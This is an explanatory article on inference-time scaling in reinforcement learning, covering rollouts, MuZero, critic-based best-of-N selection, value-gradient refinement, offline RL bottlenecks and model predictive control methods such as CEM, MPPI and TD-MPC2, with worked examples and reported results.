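# Inference-time scaling in reinforcement learning: planning, best-of-N action selection and value-gradient refinement

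## How can a trained policy act better without retraining?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards to make a sequence of decisions. Training usually produces a policy, a function (today nearly always a neural network) that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. Running the policy takes one pass, or a few, through the network for each action. Inference-time scaling means using more computation than that before each action, without changing the network's weights. The extra computation can simulate what would follow an action, compare several candidate actions, or adjust a single candidate. All three need some measure of which action is better, and the estimates of future reward already used in reinforcement learning provide one.

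### States, returns and the critic

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task such as pushing a cube onto a mark on a table with a robot arm. At each time step, the arm is in a state s (its joint angles and the cube's position), takes an action a (a motor command), receives a reward r and reaches a next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In this example, the reward is 1 when the cube reaches the mark, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

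The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, success on the first push is worth 1, on the second push 0.9 and on the third 0.81, so the return favours getting there quickly. A policy π maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions. Its value function V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s when π makes every choice. The quantity that matters most here differs from this in one respect, which is that the first action can be anything:

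$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Outside toy problems, nobody knows the true Q, so people use a learned approximation called the critic.

### Why a higher Q makes a better policy

Suppose the cube sits right beside the mark and the arm can push gently or firmly. A gentle push succeeds with probability 0.2 and a firm one with probability 0.5, and a failed push leaves the cube where it was. The policy π always pushes gently, so its value V satisfies V = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives 0.714. One firm push followed by only gentle ones has value 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.714 = 0.821, so the firm push has the higher Q^π. If that push fails, the arm is back in the same state, where the firm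 push still ranks higher. The value rises to 0.870 if the arm pushes firmly twice before going back to gentle pushes, and to 0.909 if it pushes firmly every time.

The general result is the policy improvement theorem. Let a new policy π′ choose the action with the highest Q^π in every state. That highest value is at least the average of Q^π over the actions π would take, which is V^π(s). Following π′ for one step and π afterward therefore never lowers the expected return. The same argument applies at each later step, so following π′ for more steps before returning to π never lowers it either. In the limit, π′ chooses every action, so V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state.

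A rule for choosing actions performs at least as well as π if, in every state s, the Q^π of its chosen action is on average at least V^π(s). The rule doesn't have to find the single best action. For example, it can draw a few actions from π and keep the one with the highest Q^π.

All of this holds only for the true Q^π. For example, a third action might shove the cube off the table and have a true value of 0. If a faulty critic estimates that value at 0.95, the greedy rule picks the shove every time. Comparing more actions gives a method more chances to pick one whose value the critic overestimates.

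### From backgammon to learned models

With a simulator, one can estimate Q^π without a critic by taking the action, letting π play on from there, and averaging the returns over many runs. Galperin (1994) presented this as a way to improve a backgammon program during play and called it a rollout, as backgammon players do. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996, posted online in 2025) reported the experiments. A typical backgammon decision offers about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ by only a hundredth of a point in expected score. Telling them apart took tens of thousands of simulated games, even when the program dropped hopeless candidates early. This amounted to about a million decisions by the base policy for one real move. Without rollouts, a simple network lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network player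 running without lookahead. With the same weights and five seconds of rollouts per move on 32 processors, it was about level with TD-Gammon (−0.01 points per game).

Larger networks were too slow to play thousands of games to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin cut each simulation off after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. The expected points TD-Gammon gave up per move fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018 at 65 seconds a move, or to 0.0027 at 18 seconds. They were a little suspicious of this result because TD-Gammon had also supplied the reference scores, but a smaller network improved by factors of 3.5 to 4.8 in the same test. Planners still use a short simulation with a learned value at the end.

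DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself. One network proposed moves and evaluated positions, and a tree search over the known rules used both outputs to pick the move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a conventional engine that searched 70 million. This difference in speed suggests that the network contributed a great deal to AlphaZero's play.

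AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, plans without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to compress the board or screen into a hidden state, then predict the reward and next hidden state that would follow a given action. The network also estimates the value of each state and suggests what to play. The hidden state only has to support these predictions, so it need not resemble the real board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the trained system's search time. In Go, it performed as well as a search using the exact rules at up to ten seconds a move, even though its searches during training had taken about a tenth of a second. In Atari video games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100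 simulations, which they tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

A learned predictor of this kind is called a world model. Given a state (often in compressed form) and an action, it predicts the next state and the reward. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model is useful for planning because it is reversible. A program can go back to the same state and try a different action, whereas a real arm that has knocked the cube off the table has to carry on from there.

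### Computing at decision time and computing in advance

A world model can also be used during training. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes this from planning at the moment of action. In decision-time planning, such as backgammon rollouts, the agent plans from its current state to choose one action, then usually discards the values it computed along the way. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function across many states in advance, so that it can later act with a quick lookup. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton developed around 1990. MuZero combines the two, because its search chooses the move and also supplies the training targets for the network.

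Only decision-time planning counts as inference-time scaling, and it is not clearly a better use of computation than background planning. A rollout amounts to one step of policy improvement in the current state, while background planning can keep improving the policy until it is the best the model allows. In tasks that call for fast responses, Alver and Precup found that classical decision-time methods did worse than background ones. Modern decision-time methods did as well or better, and one reason they give is that these methods can still improve on the trained policy at test time.

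### Learning the critic from a fixed dataset

Without a simulator or a trustworthy world model, the critic is the only means of evaluating actions. Most critics are trained by temporal-difference learning. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), training moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is an action in the next state. Suppose a gentle push fails, so that r = 0, and the critic values the next push at 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.54, and training lowers an earlier estimate of 0.7 for the failed push towards it. Learning can therefore start before the outcome of the attempt is known. The drawback is that the target is itself partly an estimate, so an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

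The choice of a′ determines what the critic estimates. The critic approximates Q^π if a′ comes from the policy π, and Q*, the value of acting optimally from then on, if a′ is the highest-scoring action. Using the highest-scoring action leads to overestimation in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment. The maximum is taken over every possible action, including out-of-distribution actions unlike anything in the data. The critic's estimates for those actions are unreliable, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high. An agent that could still act would try the overrated action and discover the error.

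Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the critic about an action outside the dataset. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, trains a second network V(s) alongside the critic, using a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

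Here D is the dataset, and 𝟙(u<0) is 1 when the recorded action is worth less than V(s) and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, actions better and worse than V(s) count equally, and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, the better actions count nine times as much as the worse ones, so if half the actions recorded in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V(s) is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action recorded in that state.

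The critic then learns by ordinary squared error towards r + γV(s′), which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. An asymmetric error applied directly to r + γQ(s′,a′) would reward an action for one lucky outcome, such as a bad push after which the cube happened to roll onto the mark. The method therefore uses the asymmetric error only to compare actions.

Because the policy plays no part in these updates, policy extraction (turning the critic into behaviour) is a separate step. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic scored highly. Extraction can also be postponed until run time, when a program uses the critic to choose among sampled actions or adjust them. Those actions may appear nowhere in the data, and IQL avoids evaluating such actions only during training.

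A smaller gap is that the policy improvement theorem requires the Q-function of the starting policy, while IQL is designed to approximate Q*, which assumes near-optimal play afterwards. Acting fully greedily on the true Q* would be optimal, but using Q* to choose the best of a few sampled actions isn't guaranteed to improve the policy, because the policy may not act well enough afterwards to benefit from the chosen action.

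### The policies that supply the actions

The reference policy is the frozen policy whose actions a run-time method ranks or adjusts. Often it has been trained only to imitate a dataset, including both good and bad behaviour, without any reward. Many recent reference policies are flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small learned steps. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Training blends a recorded action with random noise in some proportion, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. At run time, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to an action. Such a policy can represent several distinct ways of doing something. If half the demonstrations push a cube from the left and half from the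 right, a flow policy picks one side, while a policy that outputs the average aims somewhere in between and may miss.

Robot policies also tend to produce action chunks, which are several consecutive actions generated and executed as one unit. Chunks make motion smoother, but a chunk of ten commands for a seven-joint arm contains 70 numbers, so finding a good chunk by trial and error is much harder than finding a good single command.

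### Three ways to spend the computation

Planning with a world model developed from the truncated rollout. The program proposes short sequences of actions, simulates each in the world model for H steps (the planning horizon), and adds the predicted rewards to a terminal value for the last simulated state. It then executes the first action of the chosen sequence and plans again from the new state. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

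Best-of-N draws N actions from the reference policy in the current state and executes the one with the highest Q(s,a). It needs no world model. Compute grows with N, but the draws are independent and can run in parallel.

The third method uses the slope of the critic. Since the critic is a neural network, a program can compute the gradient ∇ₐQ(s,a), the direction in which a small change to the action raises the score fastest. Gradient refinement starts from a finished action and moves it a little way in that direction:

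$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where β sets the size of the step. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, note that this takes a single extra line of code at evaluation. Gradient guidance, which Zhou and colleagues study, applies the critic's gradient earlier, adding it to each of the steps by which a flow policy turns noise into an action.

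The weights of the policy, the critic and the world model (if there is one) stay frozen, and the computation changes only the action about to be executed. Park and colleagues also tried test-time training, which keeps the critic fixed but continues to update the policy's weights in the states encountered during evaluation, so it is a form of retraining.

### The test suites

Most of the experiments on these methods use four collections of simulated tasks.

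- D4RL supplies fixed datasets for offline learning: walking and hopping bodies, a dexterous hand, a kitchen, and a four-legged "ant" in a maze, where the policy has to stitch together pieces of several mediocre trajectories.
- OGBench is a newer offline suite built around reaching specified goals, with larger mazes and with robot arms that rearrange cubes and solve puzzles; it also has versions with a single fixed task.
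- DeepMind Control covers continuous control of simulated bodies, from a pole balanced on a cart up to a humanoid and a dog, and agents normally learn it by interacting with the simulator.
- HumanoidBench puts a simulated humanoid robot with dexterous hands through walking, balancing and whole-body manipulation tasks.

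## Why does training leave something to gain?

Many policies were trained against the same critic that a run-time method uses. If that training fully succeeded, using the critic again would achieve nothing. Suppose the critic's highest score for any action in some state is 0.8, and the policy has learned to output only actions that score 0.8. The best of a hundred samples then also scores 0.8. Gradient refinement can't help either, since no change to the action can raise a score already at its maximum.

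In *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models*, Espinosa-Dice, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a fast kind of flow policy against a critic, then pick the best of several samples at run time. They concede that no theorem guarantees a gain, because they rank the samples with a learned estimate rather than a true reward. But they argue that ranking may still recover performance lost to imperfect optimisation during training.

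The policy would fall short of the critic's maximum even with perfect optimisation, because its training objective also includes a term that keeps it close to the dataset. Sampling several actions and picking the one the critic scores highest can raise the score by weakening the effect of that term. This carries a risk, since the term is there to keep the policy away from actions that the critic overrates.

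### What training can leave unused

The gap is widest when the policy has only learned to imitate. Zhou and colleagues deliberately train their policy without reward and leave all the improvement to run time. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an imitation policy on Puzzle-4x4, an OGBench task in which a robot arm presses buttons to solve a puzzle. The policy never succeeded when it executed its first sample, but it succeeded 78.2% of the time when an IQL critic chose among 16 of its samples.

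A policy that did train against its critic may have stopped short of the best action. With continuous actions, nobody can score every option, so training usually moves the policy's output uphill on the critic's score and stops at a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, measure the shortfall in a state s as

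$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

One experiment modified standard locomotion and balancing tasks so that only certain regions of the action space have any effect, which gives the critic's scores many separate peaks. The agent has several policy networks that each propose an action, and the critic picks one. Once the agent had reached near-optimal performance, removing all but one of the policy networks while leaving the critic unchanged made performance drop sharply. The remaining network therefore wasn't finding the actions that the critic rated best. In the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the scores have a simpler shape, a single policy network did just as well.

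Lin and colleagues tested the greedy-policy argument more directly by ranking samples from a policy already trained with an IQL critic. Success on Puzzle-4x4 was 32.0% with one sample, 63.6% with the better of two and 71.6% with the best of four. A policy that was already greedy could not have gained so much from a second sample. Success fell to 64.9% with eight samples and was 66.2% with 32. From eight samples on, the imitation policy did better than the trained one.

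Training also leaves a gap in unfamiliar states. It fits the policy to states in the dataset, but at run time small errors add up and lead the policy to other states. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts this among the practical bottlenecks of offline learning. A policy that is perfectly greedy in every training state may choose badly in a new one, where a critic that generalises better can correct it. However, the critic may not generalise better. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes value predictions as highly unreliable in states that combine objects in ways training never covered.

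The greedy-policy argument doesn't apply to planning with a world model, because it assumes that the critic used in training also scores the actions at inference. A critic may overrate a push that sends the cube towards the edge of the table, while a simulation of the next few steps predicts the fall. Backgammon rollouts, including truncated ones, also simulated future moves, but they used the exact rules of the game, whereas a learned model can predict the next state wrongly.

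### Is the critic or the policy to blame?

When Park and colleagues published their study in 2024, offline reinforcement learning often did worse than imitation learning on more expert data, and most researchers blamed inaccurate value functions. They considered three possible bottlenecks: the value function is inaccurate, policy extraction makes poor use of it, or the policy generalises badly to the states it meets when it acts. Without any of these problems the policy would be optimal, so at least one of them must explain any shortfall.

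To separate the critic from the extraction step, Park and colleagues used only methods that train the critic without involving a policy. They could then extract several policies from one and the same critic. Besides IQL they used SARSA, which estimates the value of the behaviour recorded in the dataset, and contrastive RL (CRL), which does the same for goal-reaching tasks by learning to distinguish states that later followed an action from random ones. They compared three extraction methods:

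- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the weighted imitation that Kostrikov and colleagues used with IQL. The weight of each recorded action is $e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$.
- DDPG+BC trains the policy to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where a is the recorded action. The first term follows the critic's gradient and the second rewards imitation.
- Best-of-N draws its samples from an imitation policy.

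For each combination, they varied the amount of critic data and policy data separately and arranged the scores in a grid they call a data-scaling matrix. If scores rise with more policy data but not with more critic data, the policy is the bottleneck. The grids cover eight environments and 15,488 training runs. For each cell, they used eight random seeds and tuned the extraction settings separately. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over each grid.

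| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large ant maze, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large ant maze, any goal | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large ant maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
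| Robot arm, from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

On the walker task, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score, while changing the critic from IQL to SARSA moved the DDPG+BC score by two points. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 task-critic pairs. Best-of-N also often beat AWR, but outscored DDPG+BC in only one pair. Extracting the policy at run time is therefore not inherently better than doing so during training, and a policy trained with the critic's gradient can already capture most of the gain.

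Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, it can only imitate recorded actions, so its own stay within their range, whereas DDPG+BC can move slightly beyond that range towards higher scores. Second, its exponential weights waste data, because an action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². With few effective examples, the policy overfits. Third, every weight is positive, so if each state appears only once in the data, as is typical in continuous control, an expressive network can memorise good and bad actions alike and merely imitate the data.

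The grids for the any-goal ant maze fit this account. AWR's scores depended on the amount of policy data at every value of α. DDPG+BC's scores depended on the amount of policy data when α was large and of critic data when α was small, and an intermediate α gave the best results across the grid.

### Errors in familiar and unfamiliar states

For the generalisation bottleneck, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert π*:

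$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

The same error was computed over three sets of states. The training error uses states from the training data, the validation error uses held-out states from the same dataset, and the evaluation error uses the states that the policy reaches when it acts.

Park and colleagues then took IQL agents trained offline on six D4RL tasks (two ant mazes, the kitchen and three tasks for a dexterous hand) and let them continue learning by interacting with the environment. In many tasks, the evaluation error fell while the training and validation errors stayed flat. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of performance. Interaction gives the policy experience in the states it actually reaches, such as a corner of the table that no demonstration visited, and lets it correct its actions there. They infer that offline training had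 already improved the policy about as much as it could in the states the dataset covers.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect by comparing two imitation policies trained on the any-goal ant maze. Both policies received the same information, but one received the position coordinates after an invertible transformation. The two had nearly identical training and validation errors, yet one had a much lower evaluation error and performed substantially better. No critic was involved, so the difference had to come from generalisation.

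"Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?" concludes that policy extraction and generalisation often limit performance more than value learning does. It recommends collecting data that covers many states, even if the actions are noisier, and using the critic to improve actions in the states met at run time. In its experiments, moving actions along the critic's gradient improved results on many tasks.

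They acknowledge that the error measure is only a proxy. If an expert pushes the cube from the left and a policy does equally well from the right, the policy's error is large even though its actions are just as good. A flat training error is therefore weaker evidence of an optimal policy than it seems. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports a similar measure for two methods, computed on mostly unfamiliar expert states, but the differences (0.458 against 0.462 on one dataset, 0.560 against 0.582 on another) are too small to support a firm conclusion. The extraction comparison also covers only continuous actions. When there are only a few discrete actions, a program can score them all and needs no separate policy.

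### When the critic is the bottleneck

Park and colleagues found one clear exception, the large ant maze with a single goal. SARSA scored 0 there with every extraction method, while IQL reached 24 with best-of-N. Reward comes only at the end of a long route, and the agent must learn that route from mediocre trajectories, so a critic that only evaluates the recorded behaviour, as SARSA's does, helps little.

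Critics, like policies, can generalise poorly. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the learned values in a large ant maze and found high values in places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. With the same training objective, an architecture that represents value as a kind of distance between states reduced these errors. It improved results in mazes but tended to worsen them in robot manipulation.

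The most important qualification comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), by the same four authors and two colleagues. They tried to remove the bottlenecks that the 2024 study had identified by using more expressive policies and up to a billion recorded steps per task, and by dropping goals that would require generalising beyond the data. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four long tasks, and every one failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this.

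Training may leave something to gain because the tasks are long. Errors in temporal-difference targets accumulate as value passes back from one step to the next. One experiment tested this explanation in a toy task with a long row of states, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A critic trained on one-step targets had much larger errors than one whose targets summed 64 steps of reward before adding a value estimate, although both fitted their own targets about equally well. The one-step critic's errors also grew with distance from the goal. On many of the robot tasks tested, multi-step targets improved results without changing the size of the network.

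Long tasks are also hard for the policy, because even with a perfect critic, it has to learn which action suits each distant goal. Splitting the policy into one part that proposes subgoals and another that reaches them helped on a different set of tasks. Park, Frans and their co-authors call the two studies complementary, which seems fair. The 2024 result applies most clearly where the critic is already good enough that using it better would help.

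Two studies from 2026 make it hard to rank the bottlenecks in general. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) compared four value learners, each across 64 combinations of settings, using the same extraction method (AWR) throughout. On a cube task, the best success rate ranged from 18% for QRL, which learns distances between states, to 91% for GCIVL, a relative of IQL. In a large ant maze the order reversed, with 55% for QRL and 17% for GCIVL. More accurate values didn't reliably produce a better policy either. On OGBench's Scene task, QRL was better than another IQL variant at ranking goals that a trajectory reached above random ones, but its best success rate was 22%, compared with 87% for the variant. Some of these differences may reflect how well each kind of value suits AWR, which was the weakest extraction method in the 2024 comparison.

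Lin and colleagues used best-of-N with the same kind of imitation policy throughout, so their results don't have that problem. On a task with two cubes, the imitation policy alone succeeded 6% of the time. Best-of-N raised this to 26%, 61% or 79%, depending on which of three methods had trained the critic. Every critic therefore helped, and the choice of critic changed the success rate by up to 53 percentage points.

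## How does planning with a learned world model choose an action?

Model predictive control plans H actions ahead, executes only the first, and then plans again from the new state. The planning window moves forward by one step each time, so engineers also call the method receding-horizon control. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, mostly with linear models of the process.

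The planner discards most of each plan because the later steps rest on less reliable predictions. The first prediction starts from an observed state, and each later one starts from the prediction before it. Suppose the model underestimates by one centimetre how far the cube slides with each push. After three pushes without observing the cube, it is about three centimetres from where the plan put it. A program that replans after every push starts from the cube's actual position each time, so the error never exceeds one centimetre. Replanning also handles events that no model could predict, such as someone bumping the table. However, it requires a full search at every step, so some planners execute a few actions before searching again.

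### How the planner scores a plan

The score of a plan a₀, …, a_{H−1} is the sum of H discounted predicted rewards and a discounted terminal value:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t,a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H,\pi(z_H)), \qquad z_{t+1} = d(z_t,a_t)$$

An encoder compresses the current observation into the starting state z₀. The dynamics model d predicts each later state, and the reward model R predicts the reward at each step. The critic Q estimates the total reward from step H onward, assuming the policy π chooses the actions from that point. If every part were exact and actions had predictable outcomes, the best plan would do at least as well as the policy, because the policy's next H actions are one of the possible plans.

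Without the terminal value, a planner ignores rewards beyond its horizon, as Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) explain in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. Suppose the cube is six pushes from the mark and H = 3. Every plan then has a predicted reward of 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. An accurate critic provides one by estimating the value of the state where each plan ends. With γ = 0.9, three good pushes end in a state three pushes from the mark, worth 0.9² = 0.81, while three wasted pushes end in a state still six pushes away, worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. After the discount of 0.9³, the two plans score 0.59 and 0.43. A longer simulation could reach the reward without a critic, but it would take more computation and accumulate more prediction errors.

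### The cross-entropy method

Since R, d and Q are neural networks, no formula gives the best plan, and the program has to search for it. The search can treat a whole plan as one list of numbers, as Lee (2026) does in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. For a simulated dog that takes 38 motor commands per step, a three-step plan has 114 numbers. The simplest search, called random shooting, draws many plans at random and keeps the best. With 114 numbers to get right, even the best of many random plans is likely to be poor.

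The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each batch of samples to decide where to look next:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each number in the plan, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Draw N plans from these distributions and score each one in the world model.
3. Keep the k plans with the highest scores, called the elites.
4. Set μ and σ to the mean and standard deviation of the elites.
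5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then execute the first action of the final mean.

For example, if a plan is a single number, samples of 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1 might have predicted returns of 10, 11 and 9. Keeping the top two as elites moves the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.2, so the next batch falls mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. A variant in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) moves μ and σ only part of the way towards the elites' mean and standard deviation. According to the same paper, CEM is more efficient than random shooting but may perform poorly when actions have many dimensions.

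### MPPI

CEM gives both elites the same influence, although one has a higher return than the other. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead weights each sample by the exponential of its predicted return Gᵢ:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\lambda)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\,a_i$$

The temperature λ controls how strongly the weights favour the best samples. For the same three actions with λ = 0.5, subtracting the highest return from each return gives exponentials of e⁻² = 0.135, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. This subtraction keeps the numbers small without changing the weights. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 1.154, gives weights of about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. The new mean is 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.54. At a temperature of 5, the weights are more even and the mean is 0.28, close to the plain average of 0.23. As the temperature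 approaches 0, the mean approaches 0.6, the best sample.

Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) introduced the algorithm in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*. Their version keeps one plan, adds random noise to many copies of it, simulates the copies in parallel on a graphics processor, and shifts the plan by the weighted average of the noise. It minimises a cost, so the exponent has a minus sign. The models were known physics equations, and the program replanned 50 times a second. Because the method needs no derivatives, the cost can include abrupt penalties, such as a fixed amount added for a crash. In simulation, a quadrotor with this planner flew through a forest faster and closer to the obstacles than one whose planner required a smooth cost. The amount of noise mattered a great deal. In a task where a moving cart has to swing up a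 pole, the system's natural noise alone was too small, and the controller never got the pole upright.

The exponential is more than a convenient choice. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derive it by looking for the distribution q over plans V that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[S(V)] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here S(V) is the cost of a plan, p is a starting distribution and KL measures how far q departs from p. The solution is q*(V) ∝ p(V) exp(−S(V)/λ), and the weighted average in MPPI estimates its mean. The temperature λ therefore sets the penalty for departing from the starting distribution. In tests, the planner drove a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track, replanning 40 times a second. The experiments covered more than 1,700 laps and included a comparison with CEM.

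Both methods can fail when two quite different plans score well. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight into it. Another round of sampling can correct this, because plans drawn near the average then score badly. A lower temperature also helps MPPI settle on one side.

### TD-MPC2, the standard design

The original MPPI planners used a model of the physics and a hand-written cost. TD-MPC (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) learns everything in the planning score from experience. Its successor, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), has become the usual starting point for work on continuous control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s, but lists robustness and reliable deployment as open problems. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, September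 2026) still builds on this design. It changes how the critic and policy learn and how the planner uses the critic, but keeps the world model and the MPPI search unchanged.

The standard version has about 5.4 million parameters, and more than half of them belong to the critics.

| Part | What it predicts | What the planner uses it for | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A compressed state of 512 numbers | The start of each simulation | 0.17 million |
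| Latent dynamics | The next compressed state | Each simulated step | 0.84 million |
| Reward model | The reward for one step | The first H terms of the score | 0.63 million |
| Five critics | The return from a state and action | The terminal value | 3.16 million |
| Policy | An action the critics rate highly | Proposed plans and the action after the last step | 0.58 million |

Training penalises three errors: the distance between the predicted compressed state and the encoding of the state that actually followed, and the errors in the predicted reward and value. The dynamics model runs forward from its own predictions during training, as it does in planning, which makes it less prone to compounding errors. Each further step ahead halves the weight given to an error. The model never reconstructs the observation, since Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting every detail of an image, including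 the shading, wastes effort on details irrelevant to reward.

The critics learn from temporal-difference targets. Each target uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics' values for the policy's next action, which counteracts overestimation. During planning, the program averages two randomly chosen critics instead, according to Boyalakuntla and colleagues. They also point out a mismatch, because the planner chooses the actions that generate the training data but the targets are computed as if the policy acts from the next state on.

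At each time step, TD-MPC2 chooses an action as follows:

1. It encodes the observation. As the starting mean, it takes the plan from the previous time step, shifted forward by one action. This warm start saves iterations.
2. It draws 512 plans with a horizon of H = 3. It obtains 24 of them by running the policy inside the world model and draws the others from the current normal distribution.
3. It scores every plan and keeps the best 64. Their weighted mean and standard deviation define the next distribution.
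4. It repeats the sampling and scoring for six iterations, or eight if an action has 20 or more numbers.
5. It draws the action to execute from the first step of the final distribution.

The search combines the elites of CEM with the exponential weights of MPPI. Step 3 usually discards poor proposals from the policy, and good ones pull the mean towards them. TD-MPC multiplies the return by the temperature instead of dividing by it, so its setting of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2 in the formula above. With that setting, the three sample actions would get weights of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19, which are much more even than those in the worked example.

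Choosing one action takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 evaluations of the world model, according to *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026). The evaluations within each iteration can run in parallel, but the six iterations must run in sequence.

A horizon of three steps is very short compared with the 500 decisions in a DeepMind Control episode. TD-MPC2 uses a discount factor of 0.99 there, so if a task gave the same reward at every step forever, the three predicted rewards would make up about 3% of a plan's score and the terminal value the other 97%. The predicted rewards can still distinguish between plans, and the model determines which final state the critics evaluate. But an error in the terminal value enters the score at 0.99³, or 97%, of its size. TD-MPC2 therefore still depends heavily on its critic, even though it plans with a world model.

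A longer horizon would reduce this dependence only if the model stayed accurate over the extra steps. The original TD-MPC starts training with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually, because plans made with a barely trained model would mostly reflect the model's errors.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks in four suites with the same settings throughout, and it outperformed earlier methods in all four. In one of the harder tasks, a simulated arm has to pick up any of 74 different objects. TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task within the allotted training. These results cover the whole agent, including how it learns, so they don't isolate the benefit of planning at run time.

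### Planning towards a goal image

Some planners use neither a reward model nor a critic. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, a network converts it into a representation z_goal, and the planner looks for actions that bring the predicted final state close to it:

$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} \|z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2$$

DINO-WM (2025) predicts in the feature space of DINOv2, a frozen image network trained on unlabeled pictures. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) plans in a representation learned from video. LeWorldModel, a 2026 successor, learns the representation and the dynamics together from pixels. A planner can use one such model to reach many goals without learning a new reward for each.

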